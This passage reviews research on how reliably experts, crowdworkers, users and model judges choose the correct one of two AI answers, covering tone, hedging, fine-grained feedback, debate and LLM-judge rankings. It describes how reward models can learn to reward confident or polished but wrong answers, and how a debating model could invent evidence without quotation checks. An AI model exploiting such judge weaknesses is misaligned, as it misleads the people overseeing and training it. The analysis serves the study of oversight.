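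The table uses a version of kappa that works for more than two judges. If each answer wins about half the time, a kappa of 0.40 means that two experts agree on 70% of pairs, and 0.65 means about 83%. Xu and colleagues report that the experts agreed on 80% of pairs overall, compared with 73% for the WebGPT judges.

Xu and colleagues don't think these disagreements mean that one of the experts made a mistake. One physics question was how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. One answer said it doesn't, and the other compared sound to ocean waves that collide and form a new pattern. The first expert rejected the comparison because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The second chose it because it was visual and easy to understand. Both experts knew the physics but wanted different things from an answer. The first expert's objection is technically relevant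 but doesn't affect the point of the comparison, which is that waves add up. It also isn't quite right, because water in an ocean wave moves roughly in circles.

The study had no answer key, so neither the win rates nor the agreement rates measure how often the experts picked the correct answer. Their written reasons are the best evidence on that question.

### The reasons experts gave

Xu and colleagues took 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 of the WebGPT judges', and noted which qualities each one mentioned and which decided the choice. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the WebGPT judges in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the WebGPT judges'. The WebGPT judges more often based their choice on how concise or specific an answer was, qualities that are easier to judge without knowing the field.

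Experts noticed accuracy more than anything else, but how easy the answer was to follow most often decided the choice, and it did so equally often for both groups. That may be reasonable, since most of the questions came from people who had asked for simple explanations, and in many pairs both answers may have been accurate enough.

The gap between 36 and 20 probably exaggerates how much more the experts cared about accuracy. The two groups judged different questions. The experts also wrote longer explanations, averaging 174 words against 46, so they had more room to mention accuracy. And their form asked them directly whether either answer contained factual errors, and to quote and explain any they found.

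Still, some of the errors the experts caught take specialist knowledge to spot. In a pair about blood clots, the human writer said they took blood thinners to help break clots down faster. The expert pointed out that blood thinners can't break down clots, and chose the model's answer.

Another pair was about why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The model's answer attributed this to hair follicles on top being more sensitive to the hormone DHT, and to the sides and back getting less exposure to the sun and other environmental factors. The human answer began "Seems unsettled but here's a theory" and described a hypothesis in which growth of the skull and muscles during puberty stretches a band of tissue over the scalp, and DHT makes the muscles contract more and causes inflammation.

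The expert found the choice difficult but picked the model's answer. They wrote that it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, while the other answer relied on a single theory that "might not be 100 percent accurate". The expert added that baldness is genetic and that 95% of cases are due to a hereditary condition, which neither answer had mentioned.

By the expert's own account, both answers missed the main cause. The model's answer won partly because it offered a second reason, sun exposure, which fits poorly with the expert's explanation. The human answer admitted that its theory was unsettled, and the expert counted the theory's uncertainty against the answer. A reward model trained on this choice would be given only which answer the expert preferred, so it could as easily learn to reward answers that list more causes as answers that list the right ones.

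### How an assertive tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects the errors people notice. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave each model hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language, and also ran it without any such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the resulting 1,500 texts, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

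Changing the tone might also change the number of errors in a text, so the researchers checked up to 300 of the texts themselves. The table shows how often each side found a factual error, excluding texts in which the model refused the task.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
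| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found more errors in the authoritative texts than in texts with either of the other two tones, while the crowdworkers found fewer. Complexity made little difference to how often the crowdworkers found errors. The researchers' rates are rough, because they checked at most about 60 texts of each kind and knew what they were testing. But a small sample can't easily explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers think the cautious texts had fewer errors partly because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

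These crowdworkers were not specialists. The instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but their pay suggests that they spent about three minutes on each pair of texts. Xu and colleagues' experts took five to ten times as long and already knew the field, so they would presumably catch more errors. But nobody has repeated the experiment with them, and the baldness pair suggests that tone may influence experts too.

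More assertive texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that assertiveness may raise the scores, or people may see a good answer as more assertive.

### Why hedging loses votes

A judge who misses an error still has to choose, and can then be swayed by how the answers are worded. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public collections of paired choices, one of them synthetic, for phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", or doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Plain statements won slightly more often than emphatic ones, although the researchers had expected judges to favor certainty. Hedged answers did worst, winning 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

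This dislike of hedging may be partly justified. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions and had them express their confidence, the confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. A judge who can't check the facts might sensibly prefer the confident answer. But because hedged answers are wrong more often, the hedge also helps readers see which answers most need checking.

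Readers respond to how confident an answer sounds. In another experiment by the same researchers, people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer to a hard question about capital cities and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on emphatic answers and plain statements alike nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. A wrong answer can therefore seem confident simply because it expresses no doubt.

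A simple model combines missed errors with the dislike of hedging. Suppose one answer is right but hedged, and the other is wrong but confident. If the judge notices the error, they pick the right answer. If not, both answers look correct, and the judge picks the hedged one with probability h. The right answer then wins with probability

q + (1 − q)h

where q is the chance of noticing the error. The table uses values of q from the last column of Hosking and colleagues' results, which is only a rough measure of noticing. An h of 45% is close to the mild dislike that Zhou and colleagues found, and 30% stands for a stronger one.

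| Chance of noticing the error (q) | Right answer wins if h = 45% | Right answer wins if h = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (cautious tone) | 76% | 70% |
| 21% (no instruction) | 57% | 45% |
| 9% (authoritative tone) | 50% | 36% |

A judge who rarely notices errors in authoritative answers does no better than chance if they mildly dislike hedging, and usually picks the confident wrong answer if they dislike it more. Raising q, the chance that the judge notices an error, fixes the results in both columns, which is the best argument for hiring specialists.

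An expert can also be right to reject a hedged answer. One of Xu and colleagues' questions was whether time under anaesthesia counts as sleep. The model answered that there was no clear consensus, and repeated this in several ways. The human answered "No", and compared anaesthesia to turning a phone off without charging it. The expert chose the human answer and praised the comparison. If "No" is correct, the expert chose well, and a reward model should learn from that choice.

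The reward model may learn to give lower scores to expressions of doubt in general. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model trained on the same four collections. It gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged gives the plain opening a 99.7% chance of winning, far more than the judges' mild preference. The exact figure means little, because the test used openings with no answer after them, which is unusual text for a reward model. But the scores put the openings in the same order as the judges' choices, and training a language model on such scores would make it hedge less whether or not it was right.

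### Predicting a million choices

Xu and colleagues had only 260 expert judgements. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million paired choices on about 300,000 questions that call for long answers. Most come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as the preferred answer if it has a higher score than an earlier comment on the same question, because it had less time to collect votes. Few of the judges were verified specialists, so the data reflects readers' preferences more than experts' choices.

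To find out what predicts these choices, Jahan and colleagues used language models and other automatic tools to score the answers in about 5,000 pairs on nine qualities. They then fitted a logistic regression, which weights the differences in scores, adds them up, and converts the total into the probability that an answer is chosen.

Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41 and factuality at 0.05. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that is one unit higher in coherence has a 64% chance of being chosen, compared with 51% for one unit of factuality. This fits the experts' explanations that they often chose an answer because it was easier to read or more complete.

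The weight for factuality is probably too low, however. A tool that checks facts badly produces noisy scores, and noise pulls a weight towards zero even if voters care about the facts. The qualities also overlap. Readers are unlikely to prefer irrelevant answers, yet relevance got a weight of −0.31, probably because it goes along with coherence and completeness and the regression can't separate the three cleanly.

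The regression predicted 68.3% of choices in the test set. GPT-4o, which read the question and both answers, predicted 69.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout did about as well as the regression. GPT-4o's lead of about one percentage point could be chance. The regression is less simple than it sounds, because language models supplied several of the scores it used, including the one for coherence. The three language models are far from the best available in late 2026, but better models may not predict much more accurately, because people often disagree about which long answer is better, and that limits how well any model can predict their choices. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171.

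### Asking about each error instead

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question is largely at fault. "Which answer is better?" leaves each judge to decide how much accuracy, completeness and clarity should count, so they recommend asking about such qualities separately.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a small language model with feedback on specific errors in its answers. They gave it questions along with passages that contained the information it needed. Workers marked three kinds of error: parts of sentences that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent; sentences with facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support; and information missing from the answer as a whole. Three reward models each learned to detect one kind. During reinforcement learning, the language model received a relevance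 reward after each part of a sentence, a factuality reward after each sentence, and a completeness reward at the end. A wrong date in the third sentence therefore lowered the reward for that sentence, while ordinary RLHF gives the whole answer a single score.

For comparison, the same group of workers also chose the better of two answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a second model on those choices. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

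| | Starting model | Trained on paired choices | Trained on marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences without a detected factual error | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| Parts of sentences without a detected relevance error | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |

The detectors in this table are the same reward models used to train the third system, which gives it an advantage. But human judges also found fewer errors of both kinds in its answers than in those of the model trained on paired choices. They rated its answers more complete for 19.5% of 200 questions and less complete for 9.5%, with ties on the rest. Training on paired choices helped with facts but made relevance worse.

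The gain in overall preference was less certain. Judges preferred the model trained on marked errors for 30.5% of the questions (61 wins) and the other model for 24.5% (49 wins), a difference that could easily be chance. Even so, the model trained on marked errors did at least as well on overall preference as the model trained specifically for it.

The paired choices may have been too noisy to learn from. The reward model trained on them predicted only 57.2% of held-out choices correctly, when guessing would get about 50%, while the reward model for completeness ranked 70.9% of its pairs correctly. Workers also agreed with each other more when marking errors than when choosing between answers.

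Even with separate questions, someone must still weigh one quality against another. Wu and colleagues had to set a weight for each reward, and the rewards conflicted. Giving relevance more weight produced shorter answers with more factual errors. When they removed the factuality reward, the model stopped using the passages and made up many of its answers. Each judge makes these trade-offs privately when choosing between two answers, but when judges mark errors instead, the developer makes the trade-offs once, where others can see and dispute them.

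A better question also doesn't give judges knowledge they lack. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers directly whether each text contained factual errors, and they still missed most of the errors in authoritative texts. Wu and colleagues' workers could check facts against the relevant passages, which they were given. For questions in law or medicine without such passages, marking errors sentence by sentence would probably still require specialists.

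### When the judge is a chatbot

All of this assumes that the recorded choice is the judge's own. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, Cox (2026) reported that hundreds of contractors who help improve ChatGPT read real users' requests, summarise what each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Eight days later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

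The rules forbid contractors from using AI. In one internal document, the people who review contractors' work are told to look for an overall pattern and not to rely on AI detection tools. Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, told 404 Media that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but that is one person's impression, and Cox gives no figure for how common the practice is. It is also unclear how many of these contractors use AI to choose between answers rather than to write their critiques.

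Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. If honest judges pick the correct answer in 75% of deciding pairs, and a tenth of all judges choose at random, the overall figure falls to 72.5%. If that tenth always reverses its honest choice instead, the figure falls to 70%. Collecting more choices can make up for a loss of this size.

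Copied AI judgements could do more lasting damage, even if the AI is more accurate than the person who copies it. If many contractors use the same chatbot, they share its mistakes, such as GPT-4o's bias towards longer answers, and extra votes don't cancel them out. The contractors would also agree with each other more often, so a company that uses agreement to find careless judges could keep the ones who paste everything into the same chatbot.

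## How often people pick the right one of two when the answer is known

To measure how often judges pick the correct answer, researchers need pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and an answer key, which Xu and colleagues didn't have. Someone who guesses gets 50% of such pairs right on average.

### Programmers choosing between two programs

Code suits this kind of test because running a program shows whether it works. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, assembled 660 pairs of Python programs. Each pair contained a working program written by a person and a language model's attempt that had failed a thorough set of tests. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair. Two thirds of the team had computer science degrees, and 95% had programmed for more than two years.

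The developers' majority vote picked the working program 84.9% of the time, counting an undecided pair as half right. Liu and colleagues also had the developers judge 352 pairs in which one program was faster, and 207 in which one had a security flaw that an automatic scanner could detect. They published the range that undecided pairs add to each score, so readers can separate correct choices from the half credit for undecided pairs.

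| Which program is better? | Score | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Right, among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that works | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| The faster one | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| The more secure one | 59.7% | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% | 87% |

When the developers decided which program worked, they were nearly always right. On security, they mostly saw no difference between a safe program and a flawed one, yet none of their ratings in any of the three categories was "low confidence". On a form that didn't allow ties, most of their security choices would have been guesses.

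The 84.9% is for three developers' combined judgments. Three developers who were each right about 75% of the time would reach that figure together if they made mistakes independently and always picked one of the two answers. The 75% estimate is more relevant to training, because many collections, such as the Reddit summaries, have only one judge for most pairs. Judging was also slow, with developers spending an average of 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair and about nine minutes on a speed or security pair.

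This is close to choosing between two model answers, but some features of the test probably made it easier. The working program always came from a person and the broken one from a model, so a developer could have told them apart by style. The developers judged correctness rather than saying which program they preferred. Liu and colleagues also removed the comments, the notes that explain code to readers, because a model's comments may make faulty code "sound right".

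They tested the effect of comments only on models they had trained to judge code. With comments left in, one model's accuracy on the correctness pairs fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. If comments affect people in the same way, developers would pick the correct code less often when it includes comments, as model-written code normally does.

### Website users choosing between two maths answers

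In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of model-written answers from LMArena. LMArena is a public voting website like Search Arena, and its users can pick one answer, a tie or "both bad". The researchers selected maths questions with a definite answer from votes cast between April and July 2025. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 pairs on which their marks matched.

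In 23% of the pairs, or about 490, one answer was right and the other was wrong. Users voted for the right one 74% of the time. The other 26% presumably includes some ties, so the figure for users who picked a winner is probably somewhat higher. Users went wrong on problems with complicated formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots, where a small slip is easy to miss.

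Nobody had checked how much maths these users knew, and a person who asks a maths question may not know the answer. Some of their apparent mistakes may also be marking errors, if both of the models that marked the answers judged a right answer wrong. Even so, 74% is well above chance for unpaid, untrained people.

Both answers were right in 67% of the pairs, though, and users still picked a winner in 56% of those, so about 38% of all pairs produced a choice between two right answers. Users chose a right answer over a wrong one in about 17% of all pairs. A reward model trained on these votes would therefore learn from more than twice as many choices about style or explanation as choices of a right answer over a wrong one.

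About 78% of the answers were right. If the two answers to each question had been right or wrong independently, about 34% of the pairs would have been deciding pairs, but only 23% were. Models tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones.

### Clinicians who rated the answers they chose

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between AI answers by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to 2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The study had no independent answer key, so its data shows whether clinicians chose the answer they rated more accurate, but not whether those ratings were correct.

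In about 5,200 comparisons with complete scores, the clinicians rated their chosen answer as more accurate 61.0% of the time, equally accurate 36.9% of the time and less accurate 2.1% of the time. When they rated the two answers differently on accuracy, they chose the one they rated more accurate 97% of the time. For harmlessness, they rated the chosen answer higher in 54% of comparisons and lower in 4%.

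Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety, partly because many choices went to an answer with no advantage in accuracy or harmlessness. This is a fair warning against inferring safety from preference scores, but many of the tied pairs may have contained two accurate answers. The accuracy scores suggest that clinicians do care about accuracy when they notice a difference, though the scores may overstate this because a clinician who likes an answer may also rate its accuracy generously.

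Length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices just as well as accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues fitted a separate formula to the clinicians' scores for each group of qualities and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², where 0 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect prediction. The first group reached 0.588 and the second 0.551. They call the first group "surface" features, but that label seems wrong for completeness, because a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign may be dangerous.

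### Neuroscientists picking the real result

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested specialists on questions with known answers, though the questions did not involve comparing AI answers. Their test, BrainBench, uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team changed the results in 200 abstracts and left the background and methods unchanged. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or turn a decrease into an increase. They also had to change any later sentence that would reveal the original result, so that the new version was false but still made sense. GPT-4 made another 100 items the same way, and both people and GPT-4 checked the items for quality.

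Participants saw both versions of each abstract and picked the one they thought was real. Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists and kept 171, after excluding those who failed attention checks, never used the rating sliders or admitted to cheating. Most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, and they averaged ten years' experience. Each judged nine abstracts, and Luo and colleagues dropped any that the participant recognised.

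The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time. After each choice, they rated their expertise on the topic. In the fifth of choices with the highest ratings, they were right 66.2% of the time. That fifth contains only about 200 judgements on the human-made items, so the gain of 2.8 points could easily be chance. A neuroscientist who works on a topic may do better than one who works elsewhere in the field, but this test doesn't show a large advantage.

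Confidence was a more useful guide to whether participants were right. Luo and colleagues fitted a regression that implies an accuracy of just over 50% when a participant's confidence was 10 out of 100, and just over 70% when it was 90. These figures are rough because the published coefficient has only one significant digit, but they suggest that recording judges' confidence would help a developer decide which choices to trust.

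The 15 language models in the test averaged 81.4%. Luo and colleagues didn't ask the models which version was real. They measured how surprising each version was to a model, using a quantity called perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually appear:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Accuracy fell sharply when the models got only the sentences with altered results, so they had been using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

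People and models struggled with different items. The correlation between item difficulty for people and for a model was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so the models probably don't solve it the way a neuroscientist does.

People might score higher or lower when choosing between two abstracts than when choosing between two model answers. The two abstracts are almost identical in length, tone and style, so polish can't mislead anyone. But participants couldn't look up the result or work it out from the text, so they had to predict it, which is usually harder than checking an explanation. The answer key is also imperfect, because it records what one study reported, and some studies don't replicate. The 63.4% is best read as a measure of how well specialists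 can tell true from false using only their general knowledge of the field.

### AI researchers predicting which idea will work

The experts' average accuracy of 63.4% doesn't show whether a majority vote would do better, because that depends on whether most experts tend to choose correctly on each pair. BrainBench had only about five human judgements per item, which is too few to tell.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) pooled their experts' choices in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and took the results from published papers. The better idea was the one that won on more benchmarks, out of at least three. Both ideas in a pair were compared in the same paper, so that differences between labs wouldn't affect the result. Students checked the pairs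 against the papers in four rounds, and the share of mislabelled pairs they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last.

Wen and colleagues then gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five researchers who knew the area judged each pair. About two thirds of the researchers had published on their assigned topic, and each choice took nine minutes on average.

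| Who chose | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Wen and colleagues' trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The researchers' majority vote did no better than a coin flip. With only 45 pairs, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so these researchers might have some skill that the test didn't detect. The system got only seven more pairs right than the majority vote, and the sample is too small for that difference to show that the system is better than the researchers.

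Wen and colleagues identified the best researcher on each topic from the same pairs they used for the score, so luck inflates the 60.0% and it isn't evidence that some researchers are good at this. With an average of nine pairs per topic, the best of five people flipping coins would be expected to get about 69% right.

Agreement is misleading here as well. On average, a researcher agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but each researcher's own vote counts toward that majority, and five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. A developer who used the agreement rate to check the quality of the choices would have little warning that the majority did no better than chance.

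The researchers may also have shared a bias toward mathematically complex ideas. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which the more complex idea had lost, and found that complexity often misled the researchers.

The system was GPT-4.1, trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of the full test of 1,585 pairs, and luck can't explain that result over so many pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small models with similar training match or beat much larger models without it.

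This training uses the same format as a human preference, two options and a winner, but the result of an experiment determines the winner. Where such results exist, they are a better source of labels than these researchers' choices. Research ideas are an extreme case, however, because nobody can check a prediction by reading it carefully, whereas an expert can often find the mistakes in a model's answer that way.

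### People who haven't read the text

In the last of these tests, models supplied some of the information the judges needed but lacked. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which the judges never saw. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The judges were trained workers, not experts, and Khan and colleagues selected 21 of 30 candidates for agreeing with one another and explaining their choices well.

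The judges worked under three conditions:

- With no help, they saw only the question and the two answers, and were right 60% of the time. They could do a little better than guessing by picking the answer that sounded more plausible.
- With one adviser, a model that had read the story argued for one of the answers over three rounds. It defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judges didn't know when. They were right 78% of the time.
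- With a debate, two copies of a model each defended one answer and attacked the other's arguments. The judges were right 88% of the time.

Khan and colleagues capped both kinds of transcript at 900 words, so the debate's advantage didn't come from extra text. In the debates, both answers had a defender, so a judge could compare their evidence. Judges with only one adviser did much worse when it defended the wrong answer, often because they didn't get it to provide the quotations that would have shown the answer was wrong. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

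Debate judges also had a good sense of when they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, excluding judgements made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges got 94% of those right.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues had models write several arguments and keep the most persuasive. This made the judge less accurate when it heard from a single adviser but more accurate when it heard a debate, because the debater with the correct answer gained more. The result gives some support to the suggestion by Nakano and colleagues, after WebGPT, that debate could be a remedy for one-sided sources. But Khan and colleagues only selected among arguments, so a model trained to win debates might find tricks that did not appear in this test.

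The result depends heavily on quotations. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched, and the judges were told to trust only those. Without this check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. The judges in WebGPT had cited sources, which played a similar role, but in an ordinary paired choice the two answers may have no sources, and neither points out the other's mistakes.

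Khan and colleagues also note that their judges lacked only information. A quotation can give a judge a missing fact from a story, but it is less likely to help a judge who can't follow the proof or program being quoted.

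## Ranking models by paired choices and checking against an answer key

A judge who often picks the wrong answer may still be good enough to rank models, because a ranking pools thousands of choices. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested this by ranking the same models twice, once by paired choices and once by accuracy. All the judges were language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human choices.

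### Two rankings of the same models

Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks, or sets of questions with known answers. Two were multiple-choice and a third was partly multiple-choice. For these, the researchers removed the answer options so that models had to write an answer, and left out questions that make no sense without options, such as picking the odd one out.

The accuracy ranking used the answer key. For the other ranking, a model judge saw two models' answers to a question, without the key, and had to pick one. The judge was told that the answers might be wrong and was asked, "which answer are you more confident in that it answers the question correctly?" The Bradley-Terry formula then turned the choices into a score for each model.

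This wording makes the test easier than an ordinary paired choice, because the instructions told the judge to care about correctness.

The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The table compares its rankings with the accuracy rankings.

| Benchmark | Subject | Models ranked | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic fields | 12 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
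| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level problems | 10 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| GSM8K | School maths | 27 | 26 of 351 (7%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 13 | 6 of 78 (8%) |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

A random ranking would put about half of the pairs in the wrong order. On the first four benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The paper's abstract reports this for all five benchmarks, but a later section limits it to four, and the correlation on SimpleQA is clearly below 0.9.

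Some design choices made the models easier to rank. Remeli and Hardt dropped models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but this helped only slightly. When they restored the dropped models on GSM8K, for a total of 41, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 7% to 9%. The range of abilities probably matters more. The models on BIG-Bench Hard included both GPT-4o and Qwen3-0.6B, which has well under a billion parameters, and a judge doesn't need to be very good to tell those two apart.

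The design may also have understated the agreement between the two rankings. On the multiple-choice tests, the accuracy ranking came from the original questions with their options, while the judge compared answers written without the options. Some models may be better at one format than the other, and the comparison counts any such difference as an error in the judge's ranking.

The measure also treats all misplaced pairs alike. Ranking the best of ten models sixth misplaces five pairs, the same number as swapping five separate pairs of neighbours. The first error would matter much more to someone who only wants to know which model is best.

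### How weak choices add up to a good ranking

Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%, independently of each other. A is right and B is wrong on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the questions, and B is right and A is wrong on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. These deciding pairs make up 46% of the total, and in the other 54% both answers are right or both are wrong.

Now suppose a judge picks the correct answer in only 65% of deciding pairs and splits the rest evenly. A's share of the wins is

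0.28 × 0.65 + 0.18 × 0.35 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 51.5%

That lead is tiny, but it shows up with enough choices. If the choices are independent, A has about an 83% chance of being ahead after 1,000 comparisons and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000. In Remeli and Hardt's study, each model took part in about 1,000 comparisons on GPQA Diamond and nearly 18,000 on BIG-Bench Hard.

Style can reverse the order. If B writes more attractively and wins 55% of the pairs that are not deciding pairs, A's share falls to

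0.28 × 0.65 + 0.18 × 0.35 + 0.54 × 0.45 = 48.8%

B now ranks first although it is less accurate. Collecting more choices makes this wrong ranking more likely, and after 10,000 comparisons A has less than a 1% chance of being ahead.

Both results follow from a general formula:

A's share of wins = 50% + (accuracy gap × judge's edge) + (share of other pairs × style edge)

The judge's edge is how far its accuracy on deciding pairs is above 50%. The style edge is how far A's share of the other pairs is above or below 50%. In the example, the accuracy gap adds 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5 percentage points, and B's style subtracts 0.54 × 0.05 = 2.7 points.

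| Accuracy of A and B | Judge's accuracy on deciding pairs | A's wins if style is equal | A's wins if B's style wins 55% of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 65% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| 70% and 60% | 74% | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| 70% and 60% | 85% | 53.5% | 50.8% |
| 70% and 40% | 65% | 54.5% | 52.2% |

The second row uses the accuracy of the LMArena users who voted on maths answers. With judges like them, a modest advantage in style is still just enough to put the wrong model first. Models that differ widely in accuracy are easier to rank than close rivals, because a large gap keeps the ranking correct even when the judge is poor.

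If two models tend to fail on the same questions, fewer pairs contain exactly one correct answer, so the style term grows while the accuracy term stays the same. Two leading models with similar strengths and weaknesses would therefore be the hardest to rank this way, because their accuracy gap is small and most choices between their answers depend on something other than correctness.

### What decided the other pairs

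In Remeli and Hardt's data, both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of pairs. Only one answer was right in 26% to 37% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. These shares add up to less than 100%, perhaps because the graders couldn't classify some answers. Either way, the judge could not have based most of its choices on which answer was correct.

Remeli and Hardt tried to remove the effect of style by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model for an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and lists. They added another term for answers from the judge's own family of models. These corrections barely changed the rankings, which suggests that the judge's biases on these features were small or spread fairly evenly over good and bad models. But the corrections cover only the features that were measured, and these didn't include an assertive tone, which led crowdworkers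 to miss errors in Hosking and colleagues' study.

When both answers were right or both were wrong, the judge still tended to prefer the one from the more accurate model. Rankings based only on these answer pairs put about 16% of model pairs in the wrong order, far better than chance. Using only answer pairs with one right and one wrong answer cut the share of misordered model pairs from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

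Part of the explanation is that weaker models often kept writing after giving a final answer, either repeating it or making up new questions in the same format and answering those too. Remeli and Hardt used a model to detect such repetition on BIG-Bench Hard and found it in 65% of answers. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B.

Remeli and Hardt tested whether repetition itself swayed the judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They took pairs in which neither answer contained repetition, appended the question and answer three times to one of the two answers, and asked o3 to choose again.

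| Version of the pair | o3 chose answer A |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Repetition added to answer A | 29% |
| Repetition added to answer B | 81% |

The content of the answers had not changed, so the repetition caused the swing of 52 percentage points. On deciding pairs, where one answer was right and the other wrong, the swing was only 7 points, which chance could explain. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relied on correctness in these pairs and on repetition when correctness didn't distinguish the answers. However, the test included only 108 deciding pairs, and a true swing of up to about 20 points would be consistent with the result.

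Repetition helped the ranking because inaccurate models repeated themselves more, which need not be true of other models. Two models at the level of GPT-4o or above would probably not repeat themselves, so the judge would have to choose on some other basis, which might have nothing to do with accuracy.

### A judge that gets 95% of the questions wrong

SimpleQA consists of questions about facts that many models don't know. The main judge, gpt-oss-20b, answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, the lowest score of any model in the ranking. Its paired choices still put 80% of model pairs in the right order.

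Remeli and Hardt compared this with direct marking, in which the judge sees one answer at a time and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows the share of model pairs in the wrong order for all five judges, calculated from Remeli and Hardt's correlations.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Wrong order, paired choice | Wrong order, direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
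| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

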